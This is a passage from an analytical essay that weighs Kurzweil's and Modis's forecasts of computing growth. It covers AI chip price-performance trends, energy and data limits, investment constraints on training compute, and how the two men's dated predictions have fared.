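### Charts that change what they measure

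The rate of progress in AI chips depends heavily on what a chart counts:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw operations per second of GPUs | About 20% | 3.8 years |
| Performance per dollar of leading AI chips, earlier estimate | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 16-bit operations per second | About 36% | 2.3 years |
| Bit-operations per dollar of AI chips sold since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |
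| Dally's figures for one Nvidia chip, formats mixed | About 100% | 1 year |

The 20% and 30% figures come from an overview by Epoch AI, which counts matrix instructions and shorter number formats as improvements on top of the 20%. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) gives the figure for 16-bit operations. These estimates also cover different periods and chips, so number formats don't explain all the differences between them.

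A long chart can mix several of these measures without showing it. It may begin with general-purpose computers, measured by how fast they run ordinary programs, and end with accelerators, measured by how fast they multiply matrices of 8-bit numbers. The curve then stays steep even though most of the older programs couldn't run at the later speeds. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* avoids part of this problem by leaving out general-purpose processors and recording each number format separately.

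Adjusting for numerical precision can lengthen the doubling time considerably. Kurzweil's 2024 figures show an 11,200-fold improvement between 2005 and 2023, or a doubling every 16 months. If the 2005 computer did 32-bit operations and the 2023 computer did 8-bit operations, weighting each operation by its number of bits would reduce the improvement to 2,800-fold and lengthen the doubling time to about 19 months. If each 8-bit operation counted as only a sixteenth of a 32-bit one, as the energy costs suggest, the doubling time would be about 23 months.

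Kurzweil can defend counting calculations on shorter numbers. A network that gives equally good answers with 8-bit numbers is cheaper to run, and he said in 2001 that his projections would switch to neural-network calculations. But the older machines on the chart should then be measured on neural networks too. The gain from shorter numbers would still appear, but only once, so forecasters shouldn't project it as part of the normal trend.

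### Stacked chips as a sixth paradigm

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to follow flat chips, and accelerators already use some. Their main memory is made of stacked chips placed right beside the processor, which shortens the distance data has to travel. Blackwell's eight stacks together deliver 10 terabytes per second, about three times as much as the H100's. Blackwell also joins two processor chips, each as large as the manufacturing equipment allows. AMD's MI300X goes further and stacks processor chips on top of chips that handle memory and communication.

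Kurzweil's history suggests that a successor should already have paying customers, and these products easily meet that test. In the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for almost 80% of the AI chip spending that Epoch AI tracked.

Putting more chips into one package doesn't make each calculation much cheaper. Dally says that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting Blackwell's two chips as one, since the factory still has to make both. It also has to make each layer in a stack of processors. Packaging lowers costs somewhat, because small chips have fewer defects and short connections use less energy. But the integrated circuit lowered costs far more, because one series of manufacturing steps made all its transistors at once. Stacking would be a comparable change if factories could make many layers of processors together, as they already do with the storage cells in flash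 memory.

Heat is another obstacle, because stacked layers share the same surface for cooling. Yu and Wentzlaff expect stacking to multiply the power per unit of area, but find that it levels off for a limited number of layers. Liquid cooling could then keep all the circuits running, a more hopeful result than the forecasts of dark silicon. Kurzweil's list also includes more exotic candidates, but Dally doesn't consider computers without silicon competitive yet.

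### Two meanings of "paradigm"

Whether accelerators support Kurzweil's theory depends on what he means by a paradigm. In 2001 he defined it as "a method or approach to solving a problem" and gave shrinking the transistors on an integrated circuit as an example. But the five paradigms in his history are different kinds of hardware, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

If a new paradigm requires a new physical device, GPUs and TPUs still belong to the fifth, because they are integrated circuits. Kurzweil's own essay supports this reading, since it lists parallel processing with faster memory access and other innovations in computer design, not as a paradigm of its own. On this definition, no new paradigm has succeeded integrated circuits since they appeared around 1958. Engineers kept price-performance growing by improving the existing paradigm, which supports the exponential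 trend but not Kurzweil's explanation of it. It doesn't refute his explanation either, because transistors are still shrinking and the fifth paradigm hasn't yet run out.

If any new design method counts as a paradigm, then one paradigm did succeed another, and GPUs quite closely followed the course Kurzweil had described. They already had a market in video games when clock speeds stopped rising, and then took over much more important work. But by this definition, matrix instructions, 4-bit numbers and stacked memory could each be a paradigm too. Nearly every improvement would confirm the theory, and during any slowdown Kurzweil could say that the next method was on its way.

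The looser definition therefore needs a separate limit on how slow growth may become. The earlier limit, a doubling time of more than three years for at least a decade, would be suitable. Accelerators are well within it, with a doubling time of 21 months. Programs that can use only one processor at a time probably exceed it, because their speed has grown by only about 9% a year since 2015. Processor prices would have to fall by more than 13% a year for price-performance to double every three years. Kurzweil's reply to the S-curve objection has held up so far for neural networks, but it probably fails for sequential programs.

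## How far energy, data and capital let computing grow

Developers have kept training compute growing faster than price-performance by buying more chips and running them for longer, which takes electricity, data and money. Kurzweil's claim is about price-performance, so a ceiling on total compute wouldn't by itself refute it. But energy also limits price-performance, and his double exponential depends on growing spending.

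### More chips, better chips and longer training

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, it doubles about every five months, while the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 21 months.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 clusters, large groups of AI chips at a single site. They calculated trends from 2019 to early 2025 for those that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened:

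| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance with 16-bit numbers | 2.5-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
| Performance per chip | 1.6-fold |
| Power | 2.0-fold |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9-fold |
| Performance per watt | 1.34-fold |

More chips and better chips contributed equally to performance. But the better chips cost more, so a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much performance each year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows a similar pattern for single training runs, whose cost has risen 3.5-fold a year while their compute has risen fivefold.

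Clusters grew more slowly than training compute, partly because the table includes government machines and counts only 16-bit performance. Company clusters grew about threefold a year if gains from shorter number formats are included. Training runs also lasted 1.4 times as long as the year before. Together, these rates imply that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year (3.0 × 1.4), which is within Epoch AI's interval.

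Longer training will probably be the first source of growth to run out. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects leading systems to reach that length around 2027. It credits longer runs with about a third of the growth since 2018, although a 1.4-fold contribution to fivefold growth is closer to a fifth. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would become 3.6-fold, unless developers compensated by using more chips, which would take more power and money.

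### The least energy a calculation needs

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated a minimum for the energy ordinary computers use. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how close today's kind of chip could come to this minimum. (They give it as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, omitting the factor ln 2, but the difference hardly matters here.) Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, some 240 million times the minimum for one bit. But each operation erases many bits. By their lowest estimate, a 4-bit multiplication switches 30 transistors, which suggests about 500 for 16 bits. That puts the H100 about 500,000 times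 above Landauer's limit. With efficiency rising by 40% a year, chips would take about four decades to reach it.

No practical transistor could work that close to the limit, because heat would keep flipping its bits at random. Ho and colleagues allow 10 to 100 times more energy for reliability, and then add the energy that the wires between transistors need. With one wire for each transistor that switches, their model is:

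E = NQ + NcLV²

Here E is the energy per operation, N the number of transistors that switch and Q the heat each of them releases. The wires have a capacitance of c per unit of length, a length of L per transistor and a voltage of V. The paper gives these ranges for a chip designed entirely for efficiency:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| N, for a 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
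| c | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per meter |
| L | 12.5 to 190 nanometers |
| V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

At the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so eliminating the transistors' energy use would only halve the total. Wire energy is hard to reduce because capacitance per unit of length barely changes as wires shrink, and industry data show no real improvement since 2007.

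The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency after adjusting for the lower precision. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency rises by 40% a year from the H100's level in 2022, it would reach the central estimate around 2038 and the ends of the range around 2033 and 2043.

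Modis's argument needs a ceiling derived from physics, as this one is, rather than from a curve fitted to past growth. But the H100 is at only about 0.5% of this ceiling, so a logistic curve with the same ceiling would not fall 15% behind the exponential until around 2032.

The limit also applies to price-performance once the price includes electricity. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip became free and 200 times as efficient, the total would fall from $33,000 to $15, a 2,200-fold improvement, or only about 11 doublings. Price-performance would reach this ceiling around 2043 if it doubled every 21 months, or around 2038 if it doubled every 16 months, as Kurzweil has it. If the efficiency limit were off by a factor of five, these dates would shift by three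 or four years.

Much cheaper electricity or a different kind of computer would raise the ceiling. Ho and colleagues' estimate leaves out reversible logic, optical and analog computing, and carbon nanotubes, which include several of Kurzweil's candidates for a sixth paradigm. It therefore gives a rough date by which he needs one of those candidates to succeed.

### Electricity for the largest clusters

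Developers will run short of power at a single site long before they reach a limit set by physics. The leading cluster needed 13 megawatts in 2019. xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, needed about 300. Pilz and colleagues project that, if these trends continue, the leading cluster in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They consider the chips and the money attainable, but expect power to be the main constraint.

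The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, and projects about 945 for 2030. A 9-gigawatt cluster running all year would use about 8% of the 2030 total. That is possible, but the trend couldn't last much longer. If the cluster's power demand kept doubling every year, by about 2037 it would need roughly 1,200 gigawatts, as much as all the power plants in the United States can now generate.

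Power hasn't stopped the growth so far. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power. Pilz and colleagues had projected the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for June 2026 and a million for June 2027. The two figures may use different number formats, but that alone couldn't explain so large a gap. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

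Construction time could still slow the growth of computing. Suppose a company waits to see what one cluster achieves before it orders another ten times as large. Its compute can then grow at most about 3.2-fold a year if building takes two years, or 1.7-fold if it takes four and a half. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave the example of Meta's Hyperion data center, which was expected to be finished in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after its start.

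Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and finds that companies can build a gigawatt data center in about two years. The delays look shorter than they did, though the dates may refer to different stages of the project. Even so, unless a larger site opens first, the record will double about every eleven months instead of every seven as it grows from 1.5 million to 3.7 million.

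Companies can also spread a training run over several sites or build their own power plants. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that power infrastructure would add about 40% to the cost of the chips, and that suppliers could expand generation within three to five years. Existing plants are harder to use. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but two utilities wanted to limit it to 300 because they thought Amazon was avoiding its share of grid costs.

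Better efficiency reduces the amount of power needed. The study compared a training run projected for 2030 with that of Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 27 megawatts. The new run would take 5,000 times as many operations, but three changes would offset part of the increase:

- chips that do four times as much work per unit of energy
- 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones, which halve the energy
- training that lasts three times as long, which spreads the energy over more time

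Multiplying the gains from these three changes gives a factor of 24, so the run would need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts. But developers can't keep lengthening their runs, and they can switch from 16 to 8 bits only once. After that, power can stay constant only if compute grows no faster than the energy efficiency of chips.

### Running out of text

Larger models also need more text. Developers measure text in tokens, and a common rule calls for about 20 tokens for each parameter, or number that the model learns. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If D is the number of tokens, the model has D/20 parameters, and training compute is:

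C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

A tenfold increase in text supports a hundredfold increase in compute. To increase compute fivefold a year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text each year as the year before.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast when AI developers would use up all the public text written by people. The 2024 version estimated that search engines index about 250 billion web pages containing some 510 trillion tokens, though the token count could be from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough for training, but developers can use the same text several times, so the supply is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the paper expected developers to use up the supply between 2026 and 2032, most likely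 in 2028, when a training run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Training compute is roughly on schedule for that date. The largest training run of known size, for Grok 4 from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the formula above, this corresponds to about 40 trillion tokens, a tenth of the supply. If compute grows fivefold a year, training runs would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the middle of 2028.

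But developers now rely less on human text than the forecast assumed, because reinforcement learning can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Since late 2024, reasoning models trained this way have raised the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. So progress sped up without a matching increase in the supply of human text. The method works best for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so it may improve other skills less.

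A model can also write training text for its successor. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that producing good enough text would take about as much compute as the training itself. This would double the total compute needed, which takes only about five months of growth at the present rate. Producing the data could need much more compute than that. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero as on training the network, and growing compute by a factor of 100 takes almost three years. Models that learn mainly from the output of other models can also become repetitive and less accurate.

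Villalobos and colleagues also considered other sources of text. Social media and private messages would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Companies could also hire writers. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

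The supply of human text is limited, and developers may well exhaust it this decade. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to overcome this limit, and progress since 2024 supports that view. The shortage seems more likely to make training expensive than to stop it.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study covered two other constraints besides power and data, and estimated the largest training run that each would allow by 2030:

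| Constraint | Supply available by 2030 | Largest training run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time a calculation takes even with unlimited chips. A neural network has many layers, and each has to wait for the results of the one before. Training batches also have to run in sequence, because developers adjust the model after each batch of text. Larger batches help only up to a point. With 60 million tokens per batch, for example, a training run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP would have about 230 million batches. To finish in nine months, the chips would have to complete each batch in a tenth of a second. Amdahl's law applies here too,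 but the latency limit on training runs is more than a hundred times the size of the run the study expected by 2030.

Taking the constraints together, the study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's and continue the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured at the time. In the study's projections, power becomes the first obstacle, followed by the supply of chips.

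Two years later, this forecast looks cautious. Grok 4 used about ten times as much compute as the largest runs of 2024, so compute now has to grow only about threefold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. But developers now rarely publish the size of their training runs, so it is hard to tell whether growth has continued at the same pace since mid-2025.

Power has grown faster than the study projected. Its estimate was that the best-equipped company might have about 8 gigawatts for a single run in 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast is for more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, but that capacity may not be ready by then, and the company also needs much of its power to serve customers.

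The chips should be available too. By the study's figures, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes roughly 20 to 40 million H100-equivalents. If one company could use a quarter of the world's AI chips for it, the world would need 80 to 160 million in total. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and if that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 160 million in little more than two years.

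Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later extended the same trends in compute, power and data. Epoch AI discloses that Google DeepMind, which has an interest in its conclusions, commissioned the report. But the 2024 study's forecasts have held up well so far, although those for power were too low.

### When spending levels off

Companies can get past most of these obstacles by paying for power plants, chip factories and generated data, so money is the more basic limit. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together invested about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026. Some of this pays for buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, but AI accounts for most of the recent growth.

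The planned increase is 77%. If investment kept growing at that rate, it would reach:

725 × 1.77⁵ ≈ 12,600

At the present rate of growth, four companies would be investing $12.6 trillion in 2031. Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with almost 1% of world output, so this would be more than a tenth of current world output. By 2035, they would be investing more than all of current world output. The present rate of growth must therefore end within about a decade, whether Modis or Kurzweil is right about computing.

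Leading AI companies have also increased their computing power by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both companies grew fourfold a year while the world total kept growing threefold, their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. Once they had nearly all the world's AI compute, they could grow only as fast as the total. Continued fourfold growth would then require the world's AI investment to increase about 2.7-fold a year, since better chips provide only a 1.49-fold annual gain. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

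Rising revenue is the strongest reason to expect that investment can grow for some time. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter. Customers also want more than the companies can supply, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. These trends give little support to Modis's suggestion that people will soon stop wanting more computing power. The higher rental price also shows that compute can become more expensive for a while even as chips improve.

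The potential market is much larger. Epoch AI's 2024 study puts the world's total pay for labor at about $60 trillion a year. If AI could do a good part of that work, even trillions of dollars of investment a year might pay off. But higher revenue can't postpone the slowdown for long. If investment grew 77% a year, it would rise from 1% to 10% of today's world output in about four years, and to 30% in less than two more. It could keep growing at that rate for much longer only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

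Compute would keep growing after spending leveled off, because each year's budget would buy better chips and most of the older ones would still work. Suppose that chip purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year, that spending then stays constant, and that no chips wear out. The world's total compute would grow as follows:

| Years after spending levels off | Growth if chips improve by 49% a year | Growth if chips stop improving |
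|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 38% |
| 3 | 62% | 27% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% |
| 5 | 54% | 18% |
| Total over five years | 12.6-fold | 4-fold |

If spending had kept growing, total growth over five years would have been about 98-fold. The slowdown is severe, but neither column reaches a ceiling. With improving chips, computing settles into ordinary exponential growth of 49% a year, doubling every 21 months. But constant research spending might not keep chips improving at that rate if discoveries keep getting harder to make.

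This slowdown in total compute would be weak evidence for Modis unless price-performance slowed as well. A drop from 2.5-fold growth to 1.49-fold cuts the logarithmic growth rate by 56%. If compute followed a single logistic curve, that drop would mean it had reached 56% of its ceiling and couldn't double again. But compute could keep doubling until chips approached a limit like the one Ho and colleagues describe.

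### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of OpenAI's largest training systems would grow about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. The post predicts slower growth after 2028.

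AI systems also improve because researchers find better algorithms. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to a 12.5-fold annual increase in compute. If compute grew by only 49% a year and algorithms improved as before, the combined increase would be about 3.7-fold, and progress on a logarithmic scale would be about half as fast.

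If having less compute for experiments also slowed algorithmic progress, by the same proportion as compute growth, overall progress would fall to about a quarter of its present rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which now rises 14 points a year, would rise about 7 points a year if only compute growth slowed and about 3.5 if algorithmic progress slowed too. These estimates assume that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and efficiency combined. AI systems that did more of the research themselves could make up some of the loss, but they would also need chips to run on.

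## How the dated forecasts of both sides turned out

Several of Modis's and Kurzweil's predictions can now be checked. Modis expected transistor counts, Internet use and the US economy to slow down after 2012, but all three grew more than he predicted. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a human brain by about 2023, but it bought at most a few percent of that. Both men also base forecasts on a list of historical milestones, but those forecasts depend heavily on which events the compiler includes.

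### Transistors and Windows

In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise at most eightfold and reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. He thought Intel's next processor, Poulson, would fit this S-curve better than an exponential. Poulson came out later that year with 3.1 billion transistors, which puts his limit at about 25 billion. Apple's M2 of 2022 had 20 billion, below that limit, but the M3 Max had 92 billion a year later.

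Much of the M3 Max is a graphics processor, so it isn't quite the kind of chip Modis plotted. Nvidia's GPUs allow a comparison between chips of the same kind. The result also depends on whether one counts a single die (one piece of silicon) or a whole package, which may hold several dies.

| Chip or forecast | Year | Transistors | Multiple of the 2012 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X, one die | 2012 | 7.1 billion | 1 |
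| H100, one die | 2022 | 80 billion | 11 |
| Blackwell, one die | 2024 | 104 billion | 15 |
| Blackwell, package of two dies | 2024 | 208 billion | 29 |
| Modis's limit | Late 2020s | 57 billion | 8 |
| Doubling every two years | 2024 | 454 billion | 64 |

Even a single Blackwell die exceeded Modis's eightfold limit on growth in transistor count. It is about 1.5 times as large as the K20X's die but also about ten times as dense, so size alone doesn't explain the excess. Still, Modis was right to expect a slowdown. His limit allowed for three doublings, while Moore's law implied six by 2024. The transistor count doubled 3.9 times per die, which is closer to his limit, and 4.9 times per package, which is closer to Moore's law.

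His forecast for Microsoft Windows failed more clearly. He had placed the midpoint of the S-curve at Windows XP, which went more than five years without a successor, and expected the curve to end by the late 2020s. Windows 8 arrived in 2012, as he assumed, but Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, from July 2015 to October 2021. By his method, the midpoint has to move from XP to Windows 10 at the earliest, which means the technology he considered 69% to 80% exhausted in 2012 had not yet reached 50%.

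### Internet use and the US economy

Modis also declared the Internet rush over. He thought Internet use had reached its ceiling in the US, at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected use to grow from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. He thought a new S-curve might start after about a decade of slow growth.

The United Nations' International Telecommunication Union estimated that 5.3 billion of the world's 8 billion people were online in 2022. Even if that included everyone in the US and the EU, about 63% of the rest of the world would still have been online, almost twice his ceiling. Use in the US and the EU rose to around 90% or more.

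Modis knew that Africa, China and India would eventually have many more internet users, but he thought this would first require years of work on infrastructure, education and living standards. Cheap smartphones and mobile networks made much of that work unnecessary, and by 2022 more than a billion people in China alone were online. Internet use as a share of the population had to level off eventually, as Modis predicted, but he set the ceiling too low.

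For the US economy, he put the midpoint of his logistic curve at about 2013 and concluded that growth would "progressively slow down" from then on. The amount added each year should then have begun to shrink, but figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis show that it rose:

| Period | Average yearly increase, 2017 dollars | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2013 | About $290 billion | 1.8% |
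| 2013–2024 | About $500 billion | 2.4% |

A logistic curve passing through economic output in 1950 and 2013, with its midpoint in 2013, implies that growth would have slowed to 1.6% a year by 2024. Modis fitted his curve soon after the recession of 2008 and 2009, which probably made the slowdown look more permanent than it was. But growth had averaged about 3.5% a year in the second half of the twentieth century, so an exponential fitted to that period would have been too high by more than the logistic curve was too low.

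### AIDS and road deaths

Modis's forecast for AIDS did much better. He fitted a logistic curve to the disease's share of US deaths using data up to 1988, when many people feared that AIDS would keep spreading exponentially. The curve had a ceiling of 2.3% and nearly reached it by 1994. By his account, the next ten years of data confirmed the forecast, and the share stopped rising by 1995.

AIDS caused roughly 1% of US deaths in 1988, so Modis's data covered nearly half the curve, which is about where fitted ceilings become reliable. But effective drug combinations arrived in 1996 and cut deaths sharply, so nobody can tell how long the share would have stayed near 2%. Modis attributes the ceiling to society's "subconscious collective concern", but changes in behavior and the limited size of the groups most at risk could explain it just as well.

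He sees the same self-regulation in US road deaths, which stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year from the mid-1920s. When they fell after 1980, he argued that travelers had switched from cars to planes. But Americans now drive about twice as many miles as in 1980, and the death rate has dropped to about 12. Safer cars and roads explain the drop better, and society was not bound to keep the rate at 24.

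Modis also reports that one of his own forecasts failed. In the 1980s he expected natural gas to replace oil gradually, but twenty years later coal was keeping share that gas would otherwise have gained. He chose all these cases himself, so they don't give a success rate for S-curve forecasts.

### The end of Moore's law

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would end "no later than the year 2019." If Moore's law means a doubling every two years, he was roughly right, since the transistor count of a single Nvidia die doubled only about every three years between 2012 and 2024. His reason was that transistors would by then be only a few atoms wide and chipmakers could no longer print finer patterns. That didn't happen, and chipmakers introduced several finer processes after 2019.

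He also wrote that technology was shrinking 5.6-fold per decade in each dimension, and that the rate was rising. This forecast was clearly wrong. By Dally's figures, the spacing of wires on a chip shrank less than threefold between the 28-nanometer and 4-nanometer processes, which came about ten years apart.

His statements about what would come next are harder to check. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over when Moore's law ran out in the 2010s, but he gave no date for nanotube circuits. In 2019 engineers at MIT built a working processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors, half as many as Intel's 8086 had in 1978, but stacked silicon has done far better commercially.

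### A human brain for $1,000

Kurzweil's most precise forecast concerns price-performance. He estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023.

Nvidia's H100 cost about $30,000 that year and could do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, or 3.3 × 10¹³ for $1,000. Epoch AI's average for AI chips sold in late 2025 was 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, a unit that converts to operations on numbers of different lengths. A consumer graphics card costs less for its speed than a data-center chip. For example, Nvidia's RTX 4090 went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 and can do about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

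| Hardware | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall | In powers of ten | Target reached at 49% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in 2023, 16-bit | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 600-fold | 2.8 | 2039 |
| Average AI chip in late 2025, 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 230-fold | 2.4 | 2039 |
| Average AI chip in late 2025, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 110-fold | 2.1 | 2037 |
| Average AI chip in late 2025, 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 57-fold | 1.8 | 2036 |
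| RTX 4090 in 2022, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 48-fold | 1.7 | 2032 |

The forecast was therefore too optimistic by a factor of about 100, and the computing power Kurzweil predicted for $1,000 will probably arrive 9 to 16 years late. Two corrections roughly cancel. Kurzweil used constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2001 was worth close to twice as much as today, which narrows the gap. But chipmakers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while one connection in a neural network needs both, which widens it.

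His hundredfold allowance for less demanding neural-network calculations doesn't close the gap either. The table's performance figures already include that saving, since the chips do matrix arithmetic with short numbers. Multiplying the figures by another 100 would put the last two rows above the target but count the same saving twice.

The error came mainly from the growth rate. Kurzweil's formula starts at 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. From that starting point, the H100's 16-bit performance implies a doubling every 20 months, and the RTX 4090's 8-bit performance implies a doubling every 16 months. By the time those chips came out, computing was doubling more than once a year in his formula, so the gap between the formula and actual chips keeps widening. The average chip of late 2025, measured with 8-bit numbers, matches the level his formula gave for 2017.

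Kurzweil came closer with supercomputers, which he expected to match the brain by 2010. The fastest machine at the end of that year did 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about an eighth of his target of 2 × 10¹⁶. The record passed that target in June 2013, three years late. The hundredfold allowance would lower the target to 2 × 10¹⁴, which IBM's Blue Gene/L passed in 2005, five years early. But those machines had no special hardware for neural networks, so the higher target is fairer.

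Supercomputers get faster partly because governments spend more on them, while a $1,000 computer can't benefit from a larger budget. This may be why Kurzweil missed by three years on supercomputers and by a decade or more on $1,000 computers.

### Predictions too loose to score

Most of Kurzweil's predictions don't come with a number. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie, describes how he graded 108 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999):

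| Kurzweil's own grade | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 |
| Essentially correct, meaning within a few more years | 13 |
| Partially correct | 3 |
| About ten years off | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 |

Adding the first two rows gives a success rate of 94%. If the 13 predictions that hadn't yet come true are not counted as successes, the rate is 82%. Rennie objects that even the supposedly correct ones depend on generous readings. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and insisted that they were. A 2008 market survey forecast that they would make up about 25% of memory chips and 6% of other chips by 2015. Kurzweil also defended his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses by arguing that some existed and that he had never said they would be common.

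Other predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. Kurzweil expected people to have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he expected the US economy to grow without interruption through 2019. The economy shrank in both 2008 and 2009.

Rennie's criticism also applies to some of the successes. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that by the second decade of the century, computers would read on their own and understand what they had read. The prediction looks farsighted, and only a few years early, now that language models learn from a large part of the public Internet. But whether it was right depends on what "understand" means, and people still disagree about whether such models understand what they read.

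Kurzweil's best-known forecast about AI is easier to test. He bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass as human by 2029. The deadline is too near for either side to excuse a wrong forecast by saying it was about the distant future, but the outcome would be better evidence about software than about the price of computing.

### Turning history into a curve

Kurzweil opens *The Singularity Is Near* with graphs in which major events, from the origin of life to the Internet, come faster and faster. Modis gathered 302 events from the lists behind the graphs, grouped those close together in time, and used the average date of each group. This gave him 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang.

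To turn dates into a measure of change, he assumed that an event is more important if it changes more, or if more time passes before the next such event:

importance = change × time to the next milestone

He then treated all the milestones as equally important. If importance is always 1, the change that a milestone brings is simply 1 divided by the number of years until the next one. The latest version of the list, from Modis's 2026 paper, gives these values for the modern period:

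| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1513 | 287 | 0.003 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 | 0.010 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 | 0.022 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 0.022 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
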